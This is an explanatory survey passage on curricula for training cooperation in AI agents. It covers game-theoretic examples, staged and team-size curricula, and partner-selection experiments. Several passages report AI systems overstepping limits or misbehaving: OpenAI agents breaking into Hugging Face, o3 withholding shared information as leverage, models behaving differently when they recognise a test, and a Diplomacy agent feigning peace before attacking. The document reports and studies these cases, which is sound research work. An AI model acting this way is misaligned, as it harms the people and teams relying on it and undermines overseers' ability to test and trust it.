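# Training environment curricula for cooperation in AI agents

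## Cooperative skills, cooperative dispositions and the environments that train them

A training environment consists of the tasks an AI agent learns from, the rules for acting on them, a source of reward and, often, other agents. A curriculum is a chosen order or changing mixture of tasks, partners or rewards during training. Researchers have used both to teach agents to cooperate, which means finding and keeping to courses of action that leave all parties better off than if each acted independently. This work is part of cooperative AI, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes as AI research that helps people and machines improve their joint welfare.

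The scope for cooperation depends on how the agents' interests relate. In a common-interest game, whatever benefits one agent benefits all, for example because they share a single reward. In a mixed-motive game, interests partly agree and partly conflict. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which temptation or fear draws each agent towards an action that leaves everyone worse off if all of them take it. Only games of pure conflict, such as chess or two-player poker, leave no room for cooperation, and they are a small fraction of possible games. Machine learning research nonetheless relied on them for a long time. In a rough keyword count by Dafoe and colleagues, studies of pure conflict received 10 to 15% of the citations to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2% in economics. Dafoe and colleagues wanted environments in which an agent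 needs cooperative skill to succeed, can learn that skill from the feedback it gets, and leaves evidence that researchers can measure.

### Learning among other learners

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy so that the actions that led to high reward become more likely. A policy is the learned rule the agent uses to turn what it has observed into an action. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) defines it slightly more formally as a mapping from histories of play to probabilities over the legal actions. Training runs in episodes, each a single pass through the task from a starting position to an end such as a win or a time limit, after which the environment resets.

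A co-player is any other agent in the same environment, whether partner or rival. Co-players complicate learning because the best action now depends on what they do. *Cooperative Agents*, course material from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this field, gives the example of two friends choosing a concert. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If they go together, the one who gets their preferred concert receives 2 points and the other receives 1. Both get 0 if they split up. Against a friend whose policy is fixed, an agent can try different policies over a thousand rounds and keep the one that earns the most points. If the friend is also learning, the best policy can change as the friend's behaviour changes. If one player always chooses Stravinsky, the other never earns points for choosing Bach and learns to choose Stravinsky too. Researchers call the deliberate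 use of this effect opponent shaping.

Often the co-players are copies of the agent itself, which is called self-play. Self-play is convenient because it provides unlimited partners whose skill always matches the learner's, but the agent is never exposed to habits other than its own.

Agents built on large language models can learn by reinforcement too, which changes the model's weights. They can also adapt within one episode or prompt without changing the weights, which is called in-context learning. In many experiments on these agents, the experimenter writes instructions and observes the results, without training the agents to cooperate. Such experiments show how an existing model behaves under one prompt, so they are only indirect evidence of what a curriculum would do.

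### The four parts of cooperative competence

Dafoe and colleagues divide cooperative competence into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and use very small games to show where each comes in.

Understanding means taking adequate account of the consequences of one's actions, what others will do, and the beliefs and preferences behind their behaviour. It need not be conscious or even explicit, so a strategy that evolution or trial and error has fitted to the habits of others also counts. In a simple example, two researchers each choose one of two problems to work on. The first is happy with either problem as long as they work together, while the second does better on one of them whatever the first does. If the first researcher doesn't know which problem the second prefers, they may end up working apart, which is worse for both. Knowing the second researcher's preferences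 would be enough for the first to avoid this.

In the Stag Hunt, knowledge of the payoffs no longer suffices. Two hunters each choose stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 1. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets −1.2, and hunting hare yields 0 whatever the other does. Suppose the partner hunts stag with probability *p*. The expected payoff from stag is then

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1.2) = 2.2*p* − 1.2,

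which beats the 0 from hare only when *p* is above 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55. Both hunters may know every number in the game and still hunt hare, each from fear that the other will. Here communication helps. If one hunter announces "stag" and the other believes it, the listener's best reply is stag, and that reply gives the speaker a reason to do as announced.

The same arithmetic applies to training. An untrained co-player that picks at random hunts stag half the time. With this partner, hunting stag earns an average of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 a round, so training pushes a beginner towards hare. In the same game with a partner that hunts stag six times in ten, hunting stag earns an average of 0.12, and the beginner learns to do it.

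Commitment becomes necessary in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who both cooperate get 1 each, and two who both defect get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets −0.5. Defecting is therefore half a point better whatever the other player does. A promise doesn't change that, because a player who believes it still gains by defecting. A conditional commitment would solve the problem. If one player could bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other would get 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting.

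Repetition can do the work of a binding promise. Let both players cooperate until someone defects, and let them defect for ever afterwards. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. A player who keeps cooperating can expect 1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …, which comes to 1/(1 − *δ*). A player who defects gets 1.5 at once and 0 from then on. Cooperation is at least as good when

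1/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 1.5, that is, when *δ* ≥ 1/3.

The threat is also credible, because the best reply to a permanent defector is to defect. A milder strategy, tit-for-tat, opens with cooperation and then copies the co-player's last move. With these payoffs, defecting against tit-for-tat stops being worthwhile at the same weight of one third, and play can recover after a mistake.

The result depends on the game being open-ended. If both players know which round is the last, and each knows that the other knows, they will defect in that round, then have no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Even in an open-ended game, permanent mutual defection remains stable however much the players care about the future. A weight above one third therefore makes cooperation possible for a pair of learning agents, but does not determine whether they will end up cooperating or defecting.

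Institutions are the rules that structure behaviour among many agents. They include conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, norms backed by informal disapproval, and formal systems such as courts and contracts. In these small games, an institution either selects one of several stable outcomes or changes the payoffs. By that standard, a designer who has agents play a game repeatedly, or adds a small reward for sharing, has built a simple institution.

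None of these skills is good in itself. A negotiator who can tell honest messages from dishonest ones is better placed to deceive, and an agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. For this reason, the Cooperative AI Foundation warns in its call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, that many of the capabilities are dual-use. Hammond (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion as the three main ways multi-agent systems can fail. Collusion is itself a form of cooperation, at the expense of somebody outside the group.

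### Being able to cooperate and being inclined to

The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes a system's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its propensities, or dispositions, which are what it tends to do. Predicting a partner, communicating and keeping an agreement are cooperative capabilities, and an agent's cooperative disposition is its tendency to use them when it has the chance. The Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, an essay by Cecilia Tilli, gives deception as a clear example of the difference, since an agent may be quite capable of deceiving but seldom do it.

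Cooperative skill and disposition are hard to measure separately, because an agent that fails to help may be either unskilled or unwilling. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) found a way to separate them. They put ten copies of one language model into a shared environment for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two open tasks, each task required four out of 100 pieces of information, and other agents held most of the pieces an agent lacked. Agents could request and send pieces without penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. The instructions told the agents to maximise the group's total revenue.

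The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. To test competence, they had software truthfully answer every request, so that success depended on the agents asking for the right pieces and submitting finished tasks. To test cooperation, they had software issue the requests and let the agents decide whether to fulfil them. OpenAI's o3 reached 94.9% of a perfect team's output in the competence condition and 15.2% in the cooperation condition, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 25.6% for competence and 86.4% for cooperation. Across the eight models tested, a general measure of ability barely predicted how much a team would get done.

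The private reasoning of o3 suggests that unwillingness, rather than lack of skill, limited its cooperation. About 39% of those passages explicitly discussed withholding or bargaining leverage, though the environment had no market, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Such passages may rationalise a choice rather than produce it. But o3's output also nearly tripled when Yadav and colleagues gave senders a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece shared, which supports the same explanation. The cooperation score is still a rough measure, since the smaller o3-mini scored only 17.2% despite truthfully answering about 95% of requests in ordinary play. The result shows that skill and willingness to cooperate can diverge, but because the 2025 models received no cooperative training in the experiment, it does not show how training produces either.

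A cooperative disposition also differs from altruism. An agent that cooperates in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma loses half a point each round against a steady defector, while the defector gains 1.5. Tit-for-tat loses half a point in the first round and nothing after that. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* describes the unconditional cooperator as altruistic but exploitable, and holds that hardly anyone would deploy it. The argument is partly commercial, since most people and companies would choose an assistant that negotiates good deals for them over one that always puts the common good first, and an agent that nobody deploys brings about no cooperation. The Foundation hopes to fund work on dispositions that lead to mutual benefit even when some co-players are trying to exploit others.

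Test designers have begun to write questions that penalize excessive cooperation as well as too little. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI systems, one set of choices asks an agent to choose between justified sharing of resources, hoarding and self-sacrificing transfers. An agent fails these items if it hoards or if it gives everything away.

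A stable tendency to help can come from quite different motives. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) separates agents that value the welfare of others for its own sake from agents that help because helping serves their own goals. Two copies of one model may cooperate for either reason, and their behaviour looks the same until their rewards conflict. Then an agent that cares about its group should keep cooperating, while one that helped only because the copy shared its goals should stop. The distinction became a practical concern in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face appeared to give up some of their own chances of success to benefit the group. Perrault and Wilder think the public evidence is not enough to determine which motive explains this behaviour.

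Perrault and Wilder propose varying one thing at a time. For instance, an experimenter can change only whether the co-player will find out what the agent chose. If the agent stops helping when the co-player won't find out, it was probably helping because it expected something in return. This inference assumes that secrecy doesn't change how much the agent cares about the co-player. Perrault and Wilder want researchers to state such assumptions and combine several designs that rest on different ones. The same problem affects training, because rewarding an agent for cooperative acts reinforces whatever produced them, which may be the expectation of a return.

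### What a designer can vary

The Stag Hunt illustrates how a curriculum might work. A designer could start the learner with a partner that nearly always hunts stag and introduce less reliable partners later. Alternatively, the designer could keep the same partner and reduce the penalty for hunting stag alone. If a lone stag hunter loses 0.2 instead of 1.2, the threshold falls from 0.55 to 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17, so the learner can learn to hunt stag even with a partner that chooses at random. Later stages would restore the full penalty, and only an experiment can show whether the learner would keep hunting stag.

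The choice of training partners is separate from the choice of their order. An agent may train with copies of itself, a varied population of other agents, or people. Each option exposes it to a different range of behaviour. In the concert game above, the co-player's stubbornness alone determined what the learner came to prefer.

When an agent's co-players are also learning, each improvement on one side creates a new problem for the other. Researchers call the resulting series of challenges, which nobody chose, an autocurriculum. Competition between teams is a natural source of autocurricula. Dafoe and colleagues think it may be valuable for training cooperation within a team, though it is likely to train coercion as well.

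Designers can also decide what each agent knows. An information asymmetry exists when one agent knows something relevant that another does not, such as where the goal is or whose side a co-player is on. Hammond lists these asymmetries as a risk factor in systems of many agents. They are useful in training because an agent that already knows everything it needs has no reason to study its partners or listen to them. Designers also choose whether agents can talk, and on what terms. Cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody, was enough in the Stag Hunt, but it becomes less reliable as agents' interests diverge.

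In practice, these choices affect one another. A new partner often brings new information, and a communication channel can change how much an agent needs to know at the start. Comparisons that change one feature and hold the others fixed are therefore more informative than a result from a single environment in which agents happened to cooperate.

### How to tell whether it worked

Reward during training is the easiest figure to report. In a common-interest game, it shows how well the team has learned its task, but it gives little evidence of how the agents would perform with other partners. Two agents that train together can settle on a private convention, such as driving on the left, and score perfectly until they meet someone who drives on the right. Dafoe and colleagues report a real case in which self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles struggled with the assertiveness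 of human drivers, even in small things such as inching forward at a junction.

Researchers test with held-out partners, which are co-players used only for evaluation. A good score with such partners is evidence that the agent has learned to adapt, or at least that its conventions are common. The evidence is stronger when the partners differ more from those in training. For example, an agent trained by the same procedure from a different random seed is a much weaker test than a person.

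A harder test of disposition puts the agent in a game it has not seen before, since a tendency that appears in only one game may be just a learned response to that game. Language models are especially difficult to test this way. Tilli points out in the Foundation's essay that the classic dilemmas are well known and probably appear in the models' training data, that small changes of wording can alter the behaviour, and that some models act differently when they recognise a test. An agent that is poor at pursuing any goal may also look cooperative by accident. Tilli proposes testing for separate properties, such as trustworthiness or the ability to model others, each across many kinds of task, and then checking in simulations whether agents with those properties cooperate as predicted. She acknowledges that if the list leaves out an important property, earlier conclusions may not hold. *Agent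 Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* adds that some properties appear only in relation to other agents, so tests of an agent on its own could not detect them.

Exploitability, the last of the usual measures, is how much a co-player can gain at an agent's expense by playing selfishly. Mukobi and colleagues measured it in a variant of the board game Diplomacy. Each year, every player earns points equal to the number of scoring territories it holds minus the number of its military units, so disarming raises a player's score as long as its neighbours do not attack. Among the language models tested in 2023, agents running on GPT-4 earned the highest collective score when they played against copies of themselves.

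The researchers then replaced one player with an exploiter. It behaved like the others until they had largely disarmed or three years had passed, then switched to a policy of conquest learned through reinforcement learning, and disarmed again near the end to collect its points. A single exploiter was able to profit, and the other agents kept attributing peaceful motives to it long after its attacks began. The size of the effect is uncertain because the models are now old and the researchers ran the exploitation test only once for each choice of exploiters. Testing with a particular exploiter also gives only a lower bound on how much can be gained, since a cleverer one might have gained more, and an agent that has withstood every attack so far may still be vulnerable to an untested one.

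## Staged tasks and growing teams under a shared reward

In a common-interest game, no agent gains by letting the others down, so the agents only have to learn what to do together, but that can still be hard. Suppose ten agents must each pick the one right action out of five, and the team earns a reward only if all ten succeed. Random play succeeds with probability (1/5)¹⁰, or about once in 9.8 million tries, and a team that never earns a reward has nothing to learn from. If each agent already picks correctly 90% of the time, the team succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which is often enough to learn from.

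Curricula for such games are meant to move a team from the first situation to the second. A designer can teach each agent its own part first, begin with a small team, or temporarily reduce the penalty for failed attempts.

### Practising alone first

*CM3* (Yang, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2018) studies tasks in which each agent has its own goal and reward, but training maximises the sum of the rewards. It illustrates the exploration problem with two agents on a grid four cells wide and three high, where each has to reach the other's starting cell. The best route for an agent on its own is a straight line, but two agents taking straight lines would collide, so they have to pass on opposite sides. An agent that can't make progress alone rarely reaches the place where it would need to cooperate. Yang and colleagues calculate that agents that head for their goals half the time and otherwise act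 at random find the solution several hundred times as often as agents that always act at random.

Their curriculum therefore has a single-agent stage followed by a multi-agent stage. The designer creates the first task from the second by removing all agents but one, along with the parts of the reward and the rules of movement that depend on the other agents, such as collision penalties. This works for most simulated team tasks because the software already accepts a variable number of agents. It doesn't work when the task consists entirely of communication between agents, because removing the others leaves no task.

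In the first stage, one agent practises reaching randomly chosen goals. In the second, the full team enters the environment, and every agent starts with the network trained in the first stage. Each network also gains a new module that processes what the agent observes of the others. Training then continues on the whole network, including the parts carried over from the first stage.

The multi-agent stage also needs a way to work out which agent's action helped whom, so Yang and colleagues train a credit function, *Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*ₘ). It estimates agent *n*'s total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, if agent *m* takes action *a*ₘ in state *s*. When agent *m* updates its policy, it compares the estimated reward for each agent's goal with the average it could expect across its own possible actions, then adds up the differences over all agents. An agent can thus earn credit for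 moving out of a teammate's way even if it gains nothing itself.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on particles with crossing paths, on two simulated cars that had to swap lanes, and on a grid game called Checkers. In Checkers, one agent gains 1 point for each red square it collects and loses half a point for each yellow one, while the other has the opposite preferences. The best joint result requires each agent to clear a path for the other. The single-agent stage took 1,000 to 5,000 episodes, compared with 50,000 to 80,000 for the full team.

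In the particle tasks, the curriculum reached its final performance more than 15,000 episodes sooner than independent learners that each followed their own reward, though those learners eventually did equally well. In Checkers, it reached the best possible score 10,000 episodes sooner than COMA and QMIX, two established methods for training teams. QMIX matched the curriculum on the lane change, where the starting positions forced the cars to interact and exploration was less of a problem.

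Two ablations, repeat experiments with one component removed, separate the contributions of the single-agent stage and the credit function. Without the single-agent stage, the same networks learned more slowly and less stably in every environment. With the single-agent stage but without the credit function, agents soon learned to reach their own goals but collided often and could not maintain a cooperative solution. Single-agent practice thus made cooperation easier to discover, but the agents still had to learn it together. Each result averages only three training runs, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

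The researchers also tested the cars, which had trained on an empty road, in heavy traffic and on unfamiliar combinations of lanes. Performance hardly fell. But the simulator controlled the extra vehicles, which interacted little with the learners, so the test is better evidence that the cars can cope with a busier road than that they can cooperate with new partners.

### Growing the team

Another way to make a team task easier is to begin with fewer agents. In *Learning Transferable Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Teams*, Agarwal, Kumar and Sycara (2019) trained teams of three, then five, seven and ten agents, moving to the next size once the team reached a success rate of 85%. In their coverage task, each agent must reach a different landmark, with no landmarks assigned in advance. In the other tasks, the agents form a regular polygon around a landmark or space themselves evenly along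 a line.

The agents exchange messages whose content they learn during training. In the restricted version, messages reach only agents within one unit of distance, in an arena two units wide. All the agents share one network that accepts any number of teammates and landmarks, so a team of five can directly use a policy learned by three agents.

With restricted communication, six agents trained from scratch on the coverage task succeeded in 5% of test episodes, while a team of ten trained with the curriculum succeeded in 85%. The team sizes differ, but the larger team presumably had the harder task. The reported success rate for seven agents was 81%, slightly below the stated threshold. The curriculum was less necessary in other settings. Six agents trained from scratch reached 100% success on the polygon and line tasks, and 93% on coverage when all agents could communicate with one another.

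The network's design mattered as much as the order of the tasks. Agarwal and colleagues kept the same curriculum but replaced the part of the network that handles a variable number of landmarks with a fixed list padded with zeros. The team then failed completely at five agents with restricted communication and at seven with unrestricted communication.

They also tested policies from five-agent teams on other team sizes without further training. On coverage with restricted communication, success was 99% with six agents, 95% with seven and 74% with eight. On the polygon task, success fell from 99% with five agents to 34% with six and 8% with eight. The skill of going to a free landmark carries over to a larger team, but a polygon with one more corner requires different distances between all the agents.

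An abrupt change of team size can also undo earlier learning. In *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared abrupt and gradual changes. Performance dropped sharply when they moved a team directly from four agents to eight, or from two to four in a ball-pushing task. Their method, VACL, makes the change gradually by training on a mix of both team sizes and increasing the share of episodes that use the new size, usually twice the old one. They call this entity progression because it can apply to objects as well as agents. It gave steadier learning and better final results than the abrupt change, especially in the ball-pushing task.

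VACL also chooses the layouts within each team size. Its objective is to maximise the average success rate over all tasks, where a task is one arrangement of starting positions and goals. Let *V* be the current policy's success rate on a task, *p* the even distribution over all tasks, and *q* the distribution that training currently draws from. Chen and colleagues derive the lower bound

E*ₚ*[*V*] ≥ E*_q*[*V*] + E*_q*[*V* log(*p*/*q*)],

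where E*ₚ* and E*_q* are averages over tasks drawn from *p* and *q*. The algorithm alternates between the two terms on the right. It improves the policy on the current tasks, which raises the first, and then changes the mixture of tasks to raise the second.

This widens the curriculum. For example, suppose there are 100 possible tasks, and training draws evenly from ten that the agents always solve. The second term is then log(0.01/0.1), or about −2.3. If training expands to 20 tasks and the agents solve all of those too, the term rises to about −1.6. It reaches 0 when training covers all 100. To keep the steps small, Chen and colleagues also assume that a policy that succeeds on one task will do about equally well on tasks very close to it.

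The algorithm sorts tasks into solved, active and unsolved ones by success rate. When an active task becomes solved, the algorithm makes new tasks by shifting its positions slightly away from tasks already solved, with some random noise. It discards impossible layouts, such as those with an agent inside a wall, and adds the rest to the active set. Chen and colleagues call this task expansion. When they generated new tasks from active ones instead of newly solved ones, the active set filled with tasks the agents could not solve, and training failed.

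VACL learned a coverage task in which eight agents were rewarded only when the team had covered every landmark, while all five comparison methods failed. With 100 agents, it reached a coverage rate of 98%. The best earlier figure that Chen and colleagues found for that size was 89%, from a method that also had communication between agents and more frequent rewards. The coverage rate is the share of landmarks occupied, so 98% does not mean that the whole team succeeded in 98% of episodes. All the agents used the same policy, so each had to coordinate only with copies of itself.

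In a physics simulation taken from an earlier hide-and-seek experiment, two agents trained with VACL locked two boxes and returned to their starting points in 97.3% of attempts. None of the comparison methods got above about 5%. With four agents and four boxes, VACL still succeeded 97% of the time. The order of expansion mattered here too, and adding agents before boxes worked much better than the reverse.

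VACL also taught a seeker to use ramps to get over walls, a skill that first emerged in the original experiment through competition between teams. VACL trained a single seeker against a hider that could not move, and the seeker succeeded 99.7% of the time. This shows that a curriculum of layouts can teach the skill without competing teams, but it isn't a result about cooperation because only one agent was learning.

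### When penalties make agents play safe

Starting with easy layouts or small teams helps when success is rare. A different problem arises when agents do try the right joint action now and then, but the failed attempts cost so much that they learn to avoid it. Consider a game in which two agents share one reward and each chooses A, B or C:

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B or C |
|---|---:|---:|
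| **Agent chooses A** | 10 | −12 |
| **Agent chooses B or C** | −12 | 2 |

Both agents do best by choosing A. But an untrained partner picks each action a third of the time, so A earns an average of (10 − 12 − 12)/3, or −4.67, while B or C earns (−12 + 2 + 2)/3, or −2.67. Each agent therefore learns to choose A less often, which makes A even worse for the other, and the pair ends up with a reward of 2. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. The agents judge each action by its average result across everything their partners might do, so they miss an action that is excellent when partners respond correctly and terrible otherwise.

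If the penalty is set to 0 at the start of training, A earns an average of 3.33 against a random partner and a safe action earns 1.33, so both agents learn to choose A. When the penalty of 12 returns, A earns 22*q* − 12 and a safe action earns 2 − 14*q*, where *q* is the probability that the partner chooses A. A remains the better choice if *q* is above 14/36, or about 39%. Agents that have learned to choose A nearly always will be well above this threshold, even if they still explore occasionally.

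Lowering the penalty for hunting stag alone, as in the previous section, follows the same idea. *CURO* (Shi, Liu and Peng, 2022) tests this approach in larger common-interest games. It uses a sequence of versions of the target task that differ only in the penalty for miscoordination, which rises from one version to the next. The agents train on the mildest version until they stop improving, then move to the target task. If they don't do substantially better there than agents trained only on the target, the procedure tries the version with the next larger penalty.

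Agents can carry over what they have learned by starting the target task with their learned value function, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. Shi and colleagues point out that many bad early experiences can quickly ruin this good start. For learning methods that keep a replay buffer, a store of recent experience to train on, they therefore carry over the buffer as well. It contains examples of successful joint action, which new experience replaces only slowly. These old records also keep the old rewards, so a learner that samples from the buffer encounters the penalty gradually.

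One of their test environments has eight predators chasing eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid, and each predator sees only the cells around it. If two neighbouring predators try to catch a prey at the same time, the team gains 10. If only one tries, the team loses 2. QMIX learned nothing useful. It estimates a value for each agent's actions and combines the estimates under a rule that prevents an agent's ranking of its own actions from depending on what the others do. But in this task, catching is the best action when a teammate joins in and the worst when nobody does. QPLEX, which lacks that restriction, also failed, so being able to represent the right ranking was not enough to learn it. A weighted version of QMIX succeeded, as did QMIX with the curriculum.

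The researchers then required three predators for each catch and enlarged the game to 16 predators and 16 prey. Only the version with the curriculum still learned to hunt. In both predator tasks, a single earlier stage with no penalty was enough, but the curriculum did worse without the transferred buffer.

Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in battles from the video game StarCraft II, where the agents control one army's units and a scripted program controls the enemy. The standard reward in this benchmark counts damage to enemies but not the team's own losses. The researchers added an equal penalty for losses, and QMIX stopped learning on all four maps they tested. When they left the penalty out of a first training stage and then restored it, QMIX won nearly every battle on each map. These agents also generally took fewer losses than agents trained only with the standard reward,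 so they had not simply ignored the penalty.

In the last domain, several agents controlled different joints of one simulated robot, and the penalty for moving backwards was greatly increased. The curriculum improved one of the two learning methods on all four robots and the other on most. All the experiments used five random seeds. CURO's main limitation is that it needs an identifiable penalty for miscoordination in the reward. If agents are cautious because success takes many coordinated steps, the designer may have no single penalty to reduce.

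### Adjusting difficulty to results

A fixed order of tasks can move too fast for one team and too slowly for another. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead bases the difficulty on the team's recent results. It uses the StarCraft benchmark, which has scripted opponents at ten levels of strength. Researchers normally train at level 7 throughout.

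Jin and colleagues' scheduler regularly evaluates the team over 32 battles and records the latest win rates and rewards. It raises the opponents by one level if the average win rate is high, results are stable and the trend is upward. It lowers them by one level if wins are scarce or rewards are falling, provided the downward trend has lasted. The results required for promotion rise with the level, up to a cap. The researchers reason that moving up too early can overwrite what the agents have learned, while moving down too early wastes only a little time.

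They report an average win rate of 40% on the benchmark's hardest maps. They also report that on two maps their agents reached peak win rates 1.28 and 1.42 times sooner than the strongest comparison method. But these agents also used a new method for judging each agent's contribution, designed to keep learning stable when the difficulty changes, so these gains don't measure the effect of the adaptive curriculum alone. The curriculum varies the strength of the opponents, which are scripts that do not learn, but leaves each agent's teammates unchanged.

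Staged training may also matter for language models that divide work among helpers. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines one such arrangement, the agent swarm, as a system in which an orchestrator agent plans a task, creates subagents while the task is running, lets them work in parallel and combines their results. The subagents can have different roles, tools and underlying models.

According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a review of this field, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is the most openly documented industrial example. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator that could create subagents as one of its actions. The company reports up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. These figures show the system's scale but don't measure how much training improved its cooperation. Outsiders also cannot reproduce the training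 in full.

An orchestrator also faces the exploration problem. If it seldom divides a task well, it will rarely get a reward that favours dividing tasks. A designer could add a bonus for parallel work and remove it later, much as CURO leaves out a penalty and later restores it. If the bonus remained, the model might learn to create subagents that contribute nothing.

### What a shared reward leaves open

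Together, the experiments give good evidence that staging can build cooperative capability. The evidence on disposition is much weaker, because a shared reward removes the choice that would reveal it. For example, suppose a designer takes the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier and rewards each player with the sum of the two. The sum is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does. Cooperating now adds one point to each player's reward whatever the other player does, so neither has a reason to defect.

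In this version, an agent would learn to cooperate whether it cared about its partner or only about its own reward. Results from the Checkers game used by Yang and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward can matter a lot. Independent learners trained only on their own scores did worse than every method that trained on the team's total. The methods also differed in other ways, but Yang and colleagues attribute the result to selfish learners' difficulty in discovering actions that help a teammate but bring them no immediate reward.

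These curricula may also work only if the agents share interests. VACL assumes that a team's set of solved tasks keeps growing, and Chen and colleagues state that this holds only in fully cooperative settings. When interests conflict, a co-player may learn to exploit a strategy that previously worked, so a solved task can become unsolved again.

Suppose the designer trains an agent on the sum of both players' payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, then restores the individual payoffs. If the agent's weights stay fixed, it will probably go on cooperating, even with a player who always defects. If it keeps learning from its own payoff in single rounds, it will move towards defection.

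## Choosing the teammates and layouts an agent learns with

Most of the teams in the previous section trained with copies of themselves or with the same few teammates. A team-size curriculum changes the number of teammates but not their habits. Agents that train this way often settle on private conventions that fail with unfamiliar teammates. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small grid game called Dual Destination. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid with two green cells. They lose 1 point each step and earn 3 points for every step on which they stand on different green cells. One pair may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, and another pair may learn the reverse. Both pairs do well, but if training is equally likely to produce either convention, a red agent from one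 run and a blue agent from another will head for the same cell half the time.

More self-play doesn't fix this. In chess, self-play keeps exposing weaknesses because each side gains by exploiting them. In a common-interest game, exploiting a partner's weakness lowers both agents' reward, and neither gains by abandoning a convention on its own, so the weakness stays hidden until the agent plays with a new partner.

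Researchers use cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, to test whether agents can cooperate with partners they didn't train with. This test can miss a failure to adapt when separate runs produce agents with the same habits. For example, if every run happens to produce agents that walk clockwise, they will score well together even if they can't adapt to a partner that walks counterclockwise.

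### The Overcooked kitchen

The usual test is Overcooked, a cooking game that *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) adapted from a video game. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and take it to the serving counter, which earns both cooks 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put or interact with whatever it is facing. Nobody assigns roles, so the cooks have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

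The five standard layouts test different things. In Coordination Ring, the cooks move around a loop and get stuck if they choose opposite directions. Counter Circuit also lets them pass items across a central counter. In Forced Coordination, each cook stands in a separate part of the kitchen and can't make soup without the other.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts over 700 papers that use Overcooked to study coordination with new partners, nearly all of which ignore new kitchen layouts. Scores from different papers are hard to compare because, as *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) points out, versions of the game differ greatly in difficulty. For example, one version makes an agent act at random if it has been stuck for more than three steps.

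### Teammates of different skill

In *Curriculum Learning for Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bhati, Gottipati and colleagues (2023) asked what kind of teammate a new agent should train with. They trained two Overcooked agents together for 10,000 episodes, rewarding both for the team's total. They saved copies of one agent after 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 episodes as teammates of low, medium and high skill. A new agent then learned from scratch alongside one of these teammates, whose policy stayed fixed.

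All three fixed teammates led to a higher team reward than a partner who was also a beginner, perhaps because a fixed partner is easier to learn with. Surprisingly, the low-skilled teammate led to the best results. Its team started with a higher reward than the others, reached the top level soonest and stayed there, although the team with the medium-skilled teammate caught up by the end.

Bhati and colleagues also tracked how much of the reward came from each agent's own deliveries. With the low-skilled teammate, the student's share was close to zero throughout. They call this student a "lazy agent" because it leaves the work to its partner. The student earned its highest reward with the medium-skilled teammate, and the team reward was also one of the highest.

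However, deliveries are a narrow measure of learning. A student that fills the pots and lets its partner serve the soup would score zero but still be useful. Skill is also hard to interpret here because it stands for time spent training with one particular partner. That partner took more random actions early in training, so the 2,000-episode teammate had learned with a more erratic partner than the 10,000-episode teammate had. This may explain why the less trained teammate worked better with a beginner, but the experiment did not test it.

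To study the effect of order, Bhati and colleagues trained students with all three teammates in turn, each for a third of the 10,000 episodes. Team reward was higher at first when the teammates came in order of increasing skill. Decreasing order produced the higher team reward in the last third, when the low-skilled teammate arrived, but the student's own reward, which had been higher until then, dropped. Both orders led to a higher team reward than training with another beginner, but neither did better than keeping the medium-skilled teammate throughout.

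Bhati and colleagues conclude that it is better to order teammates from most to least skilled. The evidence is weak because the two groups of students finished with different teammates, and the low-skilled teammate produced high team rewards even without a curriculum. A fair comparison would have tested all the students afterwards with the same held-out partners. Bhati and colleagues also tried only two of the six possible orders and no random mixture. They plot means and standard deviations over five random seeds but report no significance tests. When the two original agents trained together, the split of deliveries between them varied widely from seed to seed, so five runs are a small sample for judging what a student contributes. The experiment does show that a team can earn a high reward even when the student hardly ever completes the task itself.

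### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

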